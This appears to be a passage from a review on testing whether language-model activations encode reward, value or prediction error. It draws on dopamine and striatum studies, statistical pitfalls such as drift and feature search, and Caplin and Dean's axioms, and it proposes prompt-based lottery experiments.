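| *No Answer Needed* | Correctness of the coming answer | Linear probe on activity after the question | None described by Xu and colleagues |
| *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* | Rewarded against punished paths in a maze | Directions extracted from the activity of maze-trained models | Steering with the punishment direction produced negative self-reports |

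## Why is a correlation with reward or value not enough?

Most of the evidence from language models begins with a correlation between part of a model's activity and a quantity that the researchers calculated. Neuroscientists have studied such correlations for much longer. The correlation between dopamine neurons' activity and the TD error has held up well since the 1990s, largely because researchers tested it against specific alternatives. The correlation between certain other neurons' activity and the values of actions is less certain, because the usual statistical methods also find such a correlation in recordings from unrelated experiments.

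### How dopamine neurons became linked to prediction error

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) combined recordings from single neurons in monkeys with a learning algorithm from computer science. The neurons are in two regions of the midbrain and release dopamine across large parts of the brain. Most fired a short burst when a monkey touched a small piece of apple or received a little juice, but not when it felt a puff of air on its hand.

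In one task, a monkey got juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. At first, the neurons fired just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on, and the juice no longer changed their firing. If the monkey then made a mistake and got no juice, firing dropped below its usual rate when the juice would have come.

The drop came more than a second after the light, with no sight, sound or taste to trigger it, so something in the monkey's brain must have kept track of when the juice was due. A response to pleasant events, or to events of any kind, would not show this drop.

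The TD error does. In the model of Schultz and colleagues, the light starts a series of internal markers, where $x_i(t)$ is 1 exactly $i$ steps after the light and 0 at all other times. Each marker has a weight $w_i$. The weights give the predicted value, and the error changes the weights after each trial:

$$\hat V(t) = \sum_i w_i\, x_i(t) \qquad\qquad \Delta w_i = \alpha \sum_t x_i(t)\,\delta(t)$$

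All the weights start at zero, so juice worth 1 produces an error of 1. That error raises the weight of the marker active at the time. On the next trial, the predicted value goes up when this marker becomes active, so a small error appears one step earlier. Over many trials the error moves back to the light, where it stays because nothing predicts the light. With no discounting, the error is then 1 at the light, 0 at the expected juice and −1 if the juice doesn't come. Neurons can't fire at a negative rate, so the model adds the error to a baseline rate, and a negative error appears as a drop below that baseline.

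The equation was appealing partly because nobody had designed it to fit these neurons. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had introduced TD methods in the early 1980s, drawing on studies of how animals learn. In an article from the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, the neuroscientist David Badre recalls the "striking correspondence" between the animal data and the signals in artificial learning systems. Montague remembers seven rejections of an earlier paper before it appeared in 1996. The internal markers were a convenient assumption, and Schultz and colleagues acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how the brain represents the time since a cue.

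A simpler explanation was still possible, namely that the neurons come to respond to anything that often precedes juice, whether or not the juice is a surprise. Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz (2001), in *Dopamine responses comply with basic assumptions of formal learning theory*, tested this with a procedure called blocking. They showed monkeys pictures, here called A, B, X and Y.

| Stage | Blocked picture | Control picture |
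| --- | --- | --- |
| First training | A, then juice | B, no juice |
| Second training | A and X together, then juice | B and Y together, then juice |
| Test | X alone | Y alone |

X and Y preceded juice equally often. But X appeared with A, which already predicted the juice, while Y appeared with B, which did not, so the juice after B and Y was a surprise. The neurons should respond to X and Y alike if pairing with juice is enough for learning, but mainly to Y if learning requires a prediction error.

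The monkeys learned to expect juice after Y but not after X. In the two seconds after the picture appeared, they licked for a median of 323 milliseconds with Y and 0 with X. Of 85 dopamine neurons, 39 responded to Y but not X, 16 responded to both, 30 to neither and none to X alone. When no juice followed, firing dropped in 30 neurons after Y and in only one after X. The monkeys looked at all four pictures, so they hadn't just missed X. Most of the 16 neurons that responded to both had also responded to B before B ever led to juice, which suggests that their responses didn't fully distinguish similar pictures.

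The same design would suit a language model playing a game in its prompt. Four arbitrary words could replace the pictures, and points could replace the juice. A feature that only tracks which words appear near high scores would respond to X and Y equally. The researcher would first have to check that the model's choices show blocking, as the monkeys' licking did, because a language model can reason about the written record in ways a simple TD learner can't.

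### How slow drift produces false value neurons

By 2018, many groups had reported that neurons in the striatum, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine, represent the values of actions. Between 12% and 40% of the recorded neurons appeared to do so, depending on the statistical threshold. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) showed how easily such results can arise by accident.

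In one simulation, a Q-learning program chose repeatedly between two actions. In each block of trials, one action was rewarded half the time and the other was rewarded either 10% or 90% of the time. The standard analysis counts a neuron as an action-value neuron if its trial-by-trial firing correlates significantly with exactly one of the program's two action values. At the usual 5% threshold for each value, just under 10% of neurons unrelated to either value should pass by chance.

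Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein then paired the simulated values with unrelated firing. In one case, the firing rate followed a random walk, drifting up or down by a small random amount on each trial.

| Source of the firing | Share classified as action-value neurons |
| --- | --- |
| Simulated neurons that do represent an action value | 42% |
| Simulated random walks | 42% |
| Motor cortex of a monkey in an unrelated experiment | 36% |
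| Auditory cortex of anesthetized rats | 23% |
| Rat basal ganglia, compared with values from unrelated simulations | 43% |

The striatum is part of the basal ganglia, so the last row suggests that drift could account for many of the published findings.

False matches between a neuron's firing and an action value arise because both change slowly. An action value rises over many trials as the learner gains experience, and a neuron's firing may rise over the same trials because the animal is getting tired. Each has only a few ups and downs in a session, so they often line up by chance. The usual significance test treats every trial as independent, so it overstates how unlikely such a match is.

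A standard approximation shows the size of the problem. If $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the correlations of each series with its own value one step earlier, and these correlations fade steadily over longer gaps, then $n$ observations are worth only about

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1-\rho_1\rho_2}{1+\rho_1\rho_2}$$

independent ones. With both at 0.9, 1,000 observations are worth about 105. A random walk is worse still, since it never settles around an average. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein found that doubling the number of blocks didn't reduce the false positives at all.

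One remedy is a permutation test that compares a neuron's firing with the values from its own session and with values from many other sessions. A real action-value neuron should match its own session unusually well. In the rat recordings, the test, with a stricter threshold of 1%, cut the share of apparent action-value neurons from 32% to 3.6%. But it also misses more real ones, detecting 29% of simulated action-value neurons instead of 42%.

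Their other remedy is a different experiment, in which a color on each trial signals which reward probabilities apply, and the colors come in random order. Once the animal has learned what the colors mean, the researcher compares firing with the actual probabilities, which don't drift. Values estimated from the animal's choices would drift even in this design. In simulations, this method detected 59% of the real action-value neurons and wrongly identified 8.5% of the random walks as action-value neurons, about what chance predicts.

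Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) replied by reanalyzing their own recordings from eight areas of the rat brain in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*. They used the permutation test, a version with simulated sessions, and two tests that scramble the timing of a neuron's activity while preserving how strongly it fluctuates at each frequency. With most of these methods, every area except the dorsolateral striatum had more action-value neurons than chance predicts. The permutation test found fewer, but still more than chance predicts in several areas, including other parts of the striatum.

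Shin and colleagues also argue that the permutation test can be too strict. In their task, the better side switched after every block, and blocks had similar lengths in every session. Values from different sessions therefore tended to rise and fall together or move in opposite directions. The activity of a real value neuron would correlate with values from many other sessions too, so the test would reject it. Shin and colleagues make a good case that drift doesn't explain all action-value signals, but they don't overturn the finding that older methods greatly inflated their number.

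Tests of this kind are now routine. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025) uses artificial sessions to guard against "nonsense correlations", and *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* (2026) uses session permutation.

Language models have their own sources of drift. As a prompt gets longer, the number of past games and often the topic change gradually, and so does the expected reward. The four-step averaging in the study by Demircan and colleagues adds to the problem because each average shares three of its four errors with the next. Even independent errors would give neighboring averages a correlation of 0.75.

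Their 100 runs of the two-step game would allow a permutation test, comparing the layer-34 feature in each run with the TD errors from the other 99. TD errors are probably large early in every run and small later, so a feature that only tracked how far the game had gone would match the TD errors from other runs almost as well as those from its own. But a true TD-error feature would also match the other runs to some extent, which is the difficulty Shin and colleagues describe. Changing the rules at a different random point in each run would make the two kinds of feature easier to tell apart.

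### The best match among many features

Drift makes each false match more likely, and searching through many features gives more chances to find one. Suppose a researcher has 100 independent observations of reward and 1,000 features that are unrelated to it. For any single feature, the chance correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.1, and the probability that it lies beyond 0.33 in either direction is about 0.0008. The probability that at least one of the 1,000 features does so is

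$$1 - (1 - 0.0008)^{1000} \approx 0.55.$$

The best feature will therefore typically reach a correlation of about 0.33, even though none of the features has anything to do with reward. Viewed on its own, that correlation would look highly significant.

| Unrelated features | Independent observations | Typical size of the largest correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.27 |
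| 1,000 | 100 | 0.33 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.11 |

More observations help a lot if they are independent. If drift makes 1,000 observations equivalent to about 100, the typical best match goes back up from 0.11 to 0.33.

Search alone is unlikely to explain the correlation of 0.58 that Demircan and colleagues found. Even if each of their 100 runs counted as a single observation, the strongest correlation in a search through 100,000 unrelated features would usually be only about 0.43. A more serious concern is that the runs may all share a time course, which would produce a strong correlation however many runs there were. Search is a bigger concern for the hand-picked curves of coordinate 1,517 in the study by Xu and colleagues.

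The simplest protection is to choose the feature using half of the runs and report its correlation in the other half. Another is to repeat the whole search many times, pairing activity from one run with rewards from another and keeping the best correlation each time. The correlation found with the real pairing should exceed nearly all of these. This accounts for both the search and drift, as long as the runs differ enough.

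### What a probe can learn by itself

Training a probe is also a search, because it adjusts the probe's weights until they fit the data. Xu and colleagues trained a value probe for Qwen-2.5-7B whose first layer has about 3.7 million weights. A probe that large may be able to memorize which questions the model got right.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in 2019, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied probes for grammatical properties, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing words. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 95% on nouns and verbs but 90% on random labels has a selectivity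 of only five points, so its 95% is weak evidence that the language model had organized words by grammar.

A control task for value could assign each question a random grade and use that grade for every attempt at the question. The researcher would train the probe on some attempts and test it on new attempts at the same questions. A high score would mean that the probe can identify a question and has memorized its grade. Testing on new questions, as Xu and colleagues did with GSM8K, also guards against this memorization.

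A probe that detects how difficult a question is could pass both checks, because difficulty carries over to new questions. Comparing the probe with simpler predictors, such as question length, helps reveal this problem. A stricter comparison would train the same kind of probe on a second language model's activity as it reads the same text. If the second probe predicts the first model's success equally well, the first probe is probably picking up a property of the text that any capable model could detect. The first probe should predict better if it detects an estimate specific to the first model.

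### When the signal belongs to another variable

A correlation can pass all of these checks and still reflect something other than value. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein demonstrated this with a learner that has no values at all. A single number $W$ sets its probability of choosing the first of two actions:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-W}} \qquad\qquad \Delta W = \alpha\,(2R-1)(a-P)$$

Here $R$ is 1 after a reward and 0 otherwise, and $a$ is 1 if the learner chose the first action and 0 if it chose the second. The latest choice becomes more likely after a reward and less likely otherwise. The learner comes to prefer the better action without estimating how much reward either one gives.

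Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein fitted Q-learning to this learner's choices anyway, then simulated neurons that represented only its choice probability. The standard analysis classified 38% of them as action-value neurons. Choice probability goes up with the value of one action and down with the value of the other, but noise often hides one of the two correlations, so the neuron seems to track the value of only one action.

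This example applies closely to language models because the learner uses REINFORCE, the same basic method as the simple training update described earlier. This training can produce a model that chooses well without representing the value of its options, so good choices alone are not evidence of a value signal.

Hayden and Niv (2021) argue in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* that the brain may not compute value in most choices. By value, they mean the worth of a single item on a common scale for all goods, which is closer to reward than to the sum of future rewards. Many researchers believe that the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, represents this quantity, but neurons that seem to represent it may instead reflect attention, a planned action, the vigor of a movement, the identity of an item or a preference between options.

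In one example, four actions earn 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A learner that adjusts only its choices may end up with choice strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0 for these actions. It chooses perfectly, but you can't tell from those strengths that the second action is better than the first or that the fourth is as good as the third.

They also describe an experiment in which people learned about two pairs of options. Options in the first pair sometimes brought a reward, and options in the second sometimes brought a loss. In a later test, people tended to prefer the better option of the second pair to the worse option of the first. This was a mistake in terms of value, because a chance of reward is better than a chance of loss. The preference makes sense if people had learned which option to choose in each pair and carried that habit into the test.

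Neural recordings raise a similar doubt. In an early study that Hayden and Niv discuss, neurons responded weakly to a middling reward when the alternative was better and strongly when the alternative was worse. This response resembles a preference more than a fixed measure of worth, but neurons that adjust to the range of available rewards could also produce it.

Hayden and Niv propose testing whether the signal adds up as value should. If two pictures each promise 0.1 milliliters of juice, neurons that represent value should respond to a new combination of the two as they do to a single picture that promises 0.2 milliliters. There is no reason to expect this of neurons that represent the identity of each picture. The signal should also stay the same if an experimenter changes a preference for an item without changing what the item is worth, for example through repeated exposure.

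Other studies support the view that the brain represents value. *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, a paper in *Nature*, reports the causal link stated in its title, and its abstract adds that the relevant neurons combine several aspects of a good. This makes it less likely that the signals are a mere by-product of choice, but it doesn't fully answer Hayden and Niv, because a signal for preference would also influence choices. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (2025) reports that stimulating dopamine neurons in mice was enough to create action-value signals in some neurons of the striatum.

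Shin and colleagues also found many neurons whose firing followed the sum of the two action values. Choice probability depends on the difference between the values, so a neuron that represented only choice wouldn't behave this way. The reason is in the covariance:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(Q_1+Q_2,\;Q_1-Q_2) = \operatorname{Var}(Q_1) - \operatorname{Var}(Q_2)$$

If the values of two actions vary equally, their sum and difference are uncorrelated. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein recommended this comparison. But a signal for the sum may represent how good the whole situation is rather than what each action is worth. Hayden and Niv accept that the brain can calculate values when it needs to, and these results suggest that it often carries some form of them. It is still unclear whether the brain normally chooses by comparing them.

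Both tests are easy to run using games described in a prompt. Adding five points to every outcome makes the situation more valuable without changing which option is better or by how much, so a value signal should go up while a signal for the next choice stays the same. To test additivity, a researcher could compare one prize of 7 points with a new combination of 3 and 4. Language models can add numbers for many reasons, so the comparison also needs prompts in which the same numbers count something irrelevant, such as chairs in a room.

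### Telling value apart from its changes

Value and prediction error can be hard to distinguish. According to *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal phasic and ramping reward prediction error*, several groups saw dopamine in the striatum rise steadily as animals approached a reward, and different researchers interpreted this as value, closeness to the goal or motivation. Lloyd and Dayan (2015) explain in *Tamping Ramping* that the rise seemed to challenge the prediction-error account because the animal can predict it every time, and an error should vanish once the animal has learned to predict what is coming.

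But the TD error can also rise as an animal nears its goal. Before the reward arrives, this error is roughly the change in value from one step to the next. If value goes from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, the errors are roughly 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, so value and error both correlate with closeness to the goal.

Kim, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *A unified framework for dopamine signals across timescales*, used mice on a virtual track to distinguish value signals from error signals. Each mouse ran on a wheel in front of a moving scene, with a drop of water at the end, while the researchers recorded the activity of dopamine fibers in the striatum. On some trials, the scene suddenly jumped forward. Long and short jumps ended at the same place, so a value signal should step up to the same level after either jump and keep climbing. An error signal should spike briefly, with a higher spike after the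 longer jump.

Activity in the fibers spiked after a jump. In the 2019 preprint, the peak after a long jump was 2.25 times as high as the peak of the ordinary climb, and the peak after a short jump was 1.35 times as high. When the scene froze, activity fell to baseline, even though the mouse was no farther from the water. Kim and colleagues point out that this result is ambiguous, since a mouse might take the pause to mean that the trial was over.

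They also changed the speed of the scene. The water at the end was equally close and equally large at any speed, so value should reach the same level. Instead, activity rose higher at double speed and less at half speed, as a signal for the rate of change would. A value model and an error model fitted the recordings about equally well on ordinary trials, but the error model fitted much better on trials with jumps, pauses or changes of speed. These results show what the signal follows, but not why the brain fails to cancel a climb that it could predict.

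When a language model is solving a problem, inserted text can serve the same purpose as the jumps. A researcher would interrupt an answer, add a sentence, and estimate the chance of success before and after the addition by having the model complete the answer many times from each point.

| Inserted sentence | Chance of success | A value signal should | A TD-error signal should |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
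| Large hint | 0.2 to 0.7 | go to 0.7 and stay there | spike by 0.5, then return to 0 |
| Small hint | 0.5 to 0.7 | go to 0.7 and stay there | spike by 0.2, then return to 0 |
| Neutral remark | 0.7 to 0.7 | stay at 0.7 | stay at 0 |
| Misleading step | 0.7 to 0.3 | go to 0.3 and stay there | dip by 0.4, then return to 0 |

Comparing the two hints is most useful because the chance of success is the same after both. In the study by Xu and colleagues, coordinate 1,517 peaked at key steps and dipped at a mistake, which looks more like an error signal than a value signal. Inserting many hints of different sizes would show whether the height of the peak depends on the size of the improvement. The neutral remarks should be about as improbable as the hints, since any unexpected sentence might cause a spike.

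### Rivals and their controls

Several other quantities could imitate reward, value or prediction error in a language model.

| Rival | How it could imitate the signal | Control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difficulty | Models fail more often on hard questions | Compare different attempts at one question, or two models with different strengths |
| Length | Longer questions are often harder | Compare questions of equal length |
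| Position | Errors shrink as a game goes on | Compare the same position across runs and change the rules at random times |
| Surprise | Large errors often come with unlikely text | Compare good and bad news that are equally improbable |
| Choice probability | A good step is often a likely one | Raise the reward of every option equally |
| Wording | "10 points" and "2 points" are different text | Use new wordings and sums, and the same numbers without rewards |

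Surprise is easy to confuse with prediction error because both measure a departure from expectation, but only prediction error has a sign. If a model expects 5 points and considers 1 and 9 equally unlikely, the two results are equally surprising, but the prediction error is −4 for 1 and +4 for 9. In the word-network task, Llama's features matched the TD error better than they matched surprise, but the task had no rewards, so it couldn't test whether the signal distinguishes better-than-expected results from worse-than-expected ones.

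Difficulty is harder to control for. A common approach is to subtract what question length predicts and check whether the signal still predicts success. But length is only a rough guide to difficulty, so a signal that tracks only difficulty would easily pass this test. Comparing attempts at the same question works better once an answer is under way, because only the progress differs between them.

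That comparison can't be made before the model starts writing, because every attempt then has the same text and the same chance of success. Comparing two models with different strengths can help. Suppose one solves 80% of a set of geometry problems and 30% of a set of algebra problems, while the other does the reverse. A signal for a model's own chance of success should be higher for geometry in the first model and for algebra in the second. If it is higher for the same set in both, it reflects something about the questions.

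## What would an axiomatic test of a prediction error require?

The controls described so far address one rival explanation at a time, and there may always be another that nobody has thought of. In *Dopamine, Reward Prediction Error, and Economics* (2008), the economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean instead proposed axioms that every reward prediction error signal must satisfy, whatever its scale and however the animal forms its expectations. If a signal violates one of them, no choice of reward values or learning rule can make it a prediction error.

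### Why fitting one model is not enough

Researchers usually look for a prediction error the way Demircan and colleagues did with their Q-learning program. They assume how rewarding each outcome is, choose a learning rule to calculate the expected reward, and search for activity that correlates with the resulting errors.

In *Axiomatic Neuroeconomics* (2008), Caplin and Dean give four objections to this method. First, a true prediction error can match poorly just because the researcher chose the wrong learning rule. Second, a loosely defined rival hypothesis can survive almost any result. Someone who believes that dopamine signals salience, or how striking an event is, could keep adjusting the definition of salience until it fitted the data. Third, different signals may look alike in practice. When Caplin and Dean simulated one published experiment, reward alone and the prediction errors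 from two learning rules gave almost the same curve. Fourth, comparing models only identifies the best of those tested, and even that model may miss something systematic in the data.

Economists had met the same problem with utility, the unobservable quantity that people supposedly maximize when they choose. In 1938, Paul Samuelson asked what pattern of choices would rule out utility maximization. *Axiomatic Models in Economics and Neuroscience* (Dean, 2010) gives the example of someone who picks Jaffa Cakes over a Kit Kat, a Kit Kat over Lay's, and Lay's over Jaffa Cakes. A researcher can conclude that no set of utilities explains these choices without assuming how much the person likes each snack, because Jaffa Cakes would need a higher utility than themselves.

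### The three axioms

A lottery is a list of possible prizes with their probabilities. A subject knows the lottery $p$ and then learns that the prize is $z$. In this section, $\delta(z,p)$ is the response measured at that moment, which may or may not be a prediction error. It is defined only for prizes that $p$ can produce. The lottery $e_z$ gives $z$ for certain.

The response counts as a prediction error if there is some way to assign a reward $r$ to every lottery so that

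$$\delta(z,p) = f\big(r(e_z),\, r(p)\big),$$

where $f$ rises with the reward obtained, falls with the reward predicted, and takes the same value whenever the two are equal. Simple subtraction fits this description. So does a signal that responds less steeply to bad news than to good news, as dopamine neurons may do.

Three conditions follow, for any prizes $z$ and $w$ and any lotteries $p$ and $q$ that can produce both.

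| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prize axiom ("coherent prize dominance") | The ranking of prizes is the same under every lottery | $\delta(z,p) > \delta(w,p) \Rightarrow \delta(z,q) > \delta(w,q)$ |
| Lottery axiom ("coherent lottery dominance") | The ranking of lotteries is the same for every prize | $\delta(z,p) > \delta(z,q) \Rightarrow \delta(w,p) > \delta(w,q)$ |
| No-surprise axiom ("no surprise equivalence") | Fully expected prizes all give the same response | $\delta(z,e_z) = \delta(w,e_w)$ |

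Dean explains the reasoning in *Neuroeconomics Lecture 1*. If prize $z$ produces a bigger response than prize $w$ when both come from $p$, the expectation was the same, so $z$ must be more rewarding and must also produce the bigger response when both come from $q$. If $z$ produces a bigger response from $p$ than from $q$, the prize was the same, so the expectation from $p$ must have been lower. Any other prize should then also produce a bigger response from $p$. Someone who knows exactly what is coming has no prediction error, however good or bad the prize is.

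With two prizes, the axioms are sufficient as well as necessary, so any response that satisfies all three can be written as a prediction error. With more prizes, Caplin and Dean need further conditions to rule out cycles like the one with the snacks. For example, three lotteries could each offer a different pair from three prizes. Any two lotteries share only one prize, so the prize and lottery axioms never apply. Responses to the shared prizes could still imply that the first lottery has a lower predicted reward than the second, the second than the third, and the third than the first, which is impossible for a prediction error.

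### A worked example

Suppose a player wins 5 points with probability $p$ and otherwise loses 5. The expected prize is $5p - 5(1-p) = 10p - 5$. The table compares three possible signals. Surprise is $-\log_2$ of the probability of the prize that came up.

| Chance of winning | Prediction error: win | Prediction error: loss | Reward alone: win | Reward alone: loss | Surprise: win | Surprise: loss |
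| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 0 | – | −5 | – | 0 |
| 0.25 | +7.5 | −2.5 | +5 | −5 | 2.00 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | +5 | −5 | +5 | −5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | +2.5 | −7.5 | +5 | −5 | 0.42 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0 | – | +5 | – | 0 | – |

Reward minus expected reward passes the test. The difference is higher for a win than for a loss in every lottery that allows both. Better odds of winning raise the expected reward, so they lower the difference for both outcomes. The difference is zero when a win or a loss is certain.

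A signal that tracks only reward satisfies the prize axiom. It also satisfies the lottery axiom, but only because its response to a prize never depends on the odds. It fails the no-surprise axiom because it is +5 for a certain win and −5 for a certain loss. A test without these two certain lotteries could not rule it out.

Surprise fails the prize axiom because a win is more surprising than a loss when the chance of winning is 0.25, but less surprising when it is 0.75. It fails the lottery axiom because better odds make a win less surprising and a loss more surprising. It passes the no-surprise axiom, so an experiment needs to test all three.

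A signal that tracked only the expected prize would also fail. When the prize appeared, the signal would be +5 if a win had been certain and −5 if a loss had been certain. A signal equal to the prize minus half the expected prize would fail the no-surprise axiom too, because it would be +2.5 after a win that had been certain and −2.5 after a loss that had been certain.

Dean describes the same conditions using a graph of the response against the chance of winning, with one line for each prize. The lines must not cross, they must slope in the same direction, and the response to a certain win at one end must equal the response to a certain loss at the other.

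### What happened in human brains

Rutledge and colleagues (2010) applied the axioms to brain scans. Talks that year by Caplin and Dean, on joint work with Rutledge, describe the experiment. Players could win or lose $5, and the chance of winning was 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. *Dopamine and Reward Prediction Error* (Caplin, 2010) reports that 14 people took part and that the researchers dropped two for moving too much, leaving 12 people and 2,975 trials. On each trial, the player saw two lotteries, one from the set under study and one decoy. Players kept their winnings, on top of a fee and a $100 stake.

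The scanner measured blood oxygen, an indirect and slow sign of neural activity. The researchers averaged this signal over each brain region and estimated one response for each of the eight possible pairs of prize and lottery. They did not have to specify how much people valued $5 or how people formed expectations.

Activity in the striatum, medial prefrontal cortex, amygdala and posterior cingulate cortex satisfied the axioms. Activity in the anterior insula did not, so no prediction-error model can account for it. Rutledge and colleagues suggest that the insula may respond to something like salience. A salience signal would resemble the surprise columns in the table, where the odds determine whether a win or a loss has the larger value.

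The positive results are weaker than the negative one. Caplin points out that activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, might combine two signals that arrive at different times. If one tracked the prize and the other fell as the expectation rose, their sum could pass the test even though neither signal was a prediction error.

Talmi, Fuentemilla and colleagues (2012), in *An MEG signature corresponding to an axiomatic model of reward prediction error*, used MEG, a faster method that measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Seventeen people gambled for £1 at odds shown on a pie chart. About 200 milliseconds after the result, separate signals appeared for whether it was a win and for how likely it had been. A signal that met the axioms followed at about 320 milliseconds. This order is what one would expect if the brain first registers the result and its likelihood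 separately and then combines them.

The same study shows how a looser test can mislead. The difference between the responses to losses and wins in electrical recordings from the scalp is a familiar candidate for a prediction error, partly because it grows when results are unexpected. Talmi and colleagues found a clear difference, but the separate responses to wins and losses did not satisfy the axioms. The lottery axiom applies to both responses, whereas the difference between them can depend on the odds even if only one response does.

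Liu, Linnell and Bach (2026) tested skin conductance, pupil size, heart rate and breathing in *Psychophysiological Outcome Responses in Human Pavlovian Fear Conditioning*. They reanalyzed eight studies with 264 participants and ran a new experiment with 29, in which different cues led to a painful electric shock 20%, 50% or 80% of the time. All four measures changed after a shock, and changed less when a shock was unexpectedly absent. None rose or fell steadily with the shock's probability, so none fits a prediction error.

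Liu and colleagues also wrote down conditions for surprise, such as equal responses to shock and no shock when each has a probability of 50%. The bodily measures failed those too. Testing a rival explanation directly is more informative than inferring it from failures of the axioms. But no cue in their experiments always led to a shock, so they couldn't test the no-surprise axiom. A measure that passed every other test might still have been a signal for the shock itself.

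### Lotteries for a language model

A prompt can describe the lottery and the prize to a language model. For example, the prompt could be "A box holds three river cards and one table card. A river card earns you 5 points and a table card costs you 5. You draw a card. It is a river card." With four cards, the chance of winning can be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, as in the human design.

The researcher would record activity at the second-to-last word, "river", and again at the period. Before "river", the model has read the odds but not the result. At "river", it has everything needed to compute a prediction error, and it hasn't yet written a reply that could affect its activity.

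If "river" always meant a win, the activity would differ between wins and losses partly because the words themselves differ. "Table" should therefore be the winning word in half of the prompts. Talmi and colleagues did the same with colors, so that blue meant a win for some people and a loss for others. The swap also separates the odds from the number words, because "three river cards and one table card" then describes a 0.75 chance of winning in some prompts and a 0.25 chance in others. Other prompts should state the odds as percentages, or describe a wheel or a raffle.

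Unlikely outcomes are much easier to test in a language model than in people. Human players would stop believing the odds if a 25% chance came up half the time, so Talmi and colleagues ran 540 trials per person to get about 45 for each pair of prize and lottery. A language model can get each lottery in a fresh prompt, with no memory of the others, so a researcher can include as many unlikely wins as likely ones.

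As with correlations, the researcher should choose the layer and the feature using one part of the data and test the axioms on the rest. The test data should use new wordings as well as new prompts. Talmi's result also suggests testing layers separately. Early layers might represent the prize and the odds, while only later layers represent the difference. Averaging over layers could create a difference that no single layer contains.

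### Does the model expect what the prompt implies?

The axioms don't require accurate expectations. If the model treats a 75% chance as 65%, a real prediction error still passes the test. But the model has to take the odds into account. If it ignored them and always expected zero points, its prediction error would be +5 for every win and −5 for every loss. Those values are the same as the rewards themselves, so the researcher would wrongly reject a real prediction error.

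One check is the probability that the model assigns to "river" just before the word appears, which should be close to 0.75 in the example. But this measures only the model's prediction of the text, and a model might predict the text well without using the odds to value the box.

Choices provide a second check. *Neurally Revealed Preference and Beliefs over Resolving Uncertainty* describes an experiment in which people compare lotteries. When two lotteries have identical prizes, a preference between them can only reflect beliefs about the chances. In a pilot with 55 people, the values they gave the lotteries closely tracked the chance of winning. A language model could choose between the card box and a wheel that pays the same prizes with a stated chance of winning. If the wheel's chance is raised until the model switches to it, the switching point shows what chance of winning the model assigns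 to the box.

The no-surprise axiom applies only when the model treats the outcome as certain. If the model assigns a "certain" win only a 90% chance, it expects 4 points, and getting 5 produces an error of +1. A "certain" loss produces −1 in the same way. The two responses then differ slightly, so the signal fails the axiom even though it is a perfect prediction error. Checking the model's expectations beforehand would show whether the failure comes from the signal or from the probabilities the model assigns.

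### Noise and chance

Brain recordings vary from trial to trial even under identical conditions. Caplin and Dean therefore treat each recording as a noisy reading of the true response, collect many readings for each pair of prize and lottery, and use ordinary statistical tests for each comparison. A language model's activity is almost the same every time it reads the same prompt, so repeating the prompt adds almost nothing. The relevant variation is between different wordings of the prompt. A hundred descriptions of the game, each used with all eight pairs, give a hundred observations of each comparison.

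The no-surprise axiom requires two responses to be equal, and failing to detect a difference does not establish that, because a small, noisy experiment could easily fail to detect a real one. It is better to decide in advance how small the difference must be. In the worked example, the responses to an unlikely win and an unlikely loss differ by 15 (from +7.5 to −7.5). The researcher could require the responses to the two certain prizes to differ by less than a tenth of that, or 1.5. If this difference varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 5, a 90% confidence interval from 25 wordings extends about 1.7 on either side of the average, which is too wide to fit within 1.5 of zero whatever the average is. With 100 wordings, it extends about 0.8, which is narrow enough if the average is close to zero.

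The other two axioms are fairly easy to satisfy by chance. They depend only on the order of six average responses, one for a win and one for a loss at each of the three uncertain lotteries. Six numbers can come in 720 orders, and 60 of these satisfy both axioms, so pure noise would pass 1 time in 12. If the researcher also requires that wins rank above losses and that better odds of winning lower the response, as anyone would expect of a reward signal, only 5 orders pass, or 1 in 144. But about 57 of the 8,192 coordinates in a layer of Llama 3 70B would still pass by chance, so each difference also has to be statistically reliable.

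Real data may also come close to the axioms without satisfying them. Dean discusses an experiment in which 93 people each made 50 choices. Only 22 were perfectly consistent with maximizing any utility function, but 91 were more consistent than 95% of simulated people who chose at random. If a feature meets the axioms for 95 of 100 wordings, researchers should likewise compare it with other features, and with the same feature after shuffling the labels, before rejecting it.

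### What would count as failure?

| Result | Axiom | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wins rank above losses at some odds and below them at others | Prize axiom fails | Surprise or salience |
| Better odds lower the response to wins but raise it for losses | Lottery axiom fails | Surprise or salience |
| Better odds lower the response to wins and don't affect losses | Lottery axiom fails | A signal for good news only |
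| Certain wins and certain losses differ | No-surprise axiom fails | The prize itself, the expectation, or a model that doubts the stated certainty |
| Nothing changes the response | All three hold | No signal |

The last row is easy to overlook. A feature that is always zero satisfies every axiom, because it doesn't rank any prizes or lotteries and it treats all prizes that were fully expected alike. Formally, it is the prediction error of a subject who finds all prizes equally rewarding. A useful test must therefore also require the feature to differ clearly between wins and losses, and between lotteries.

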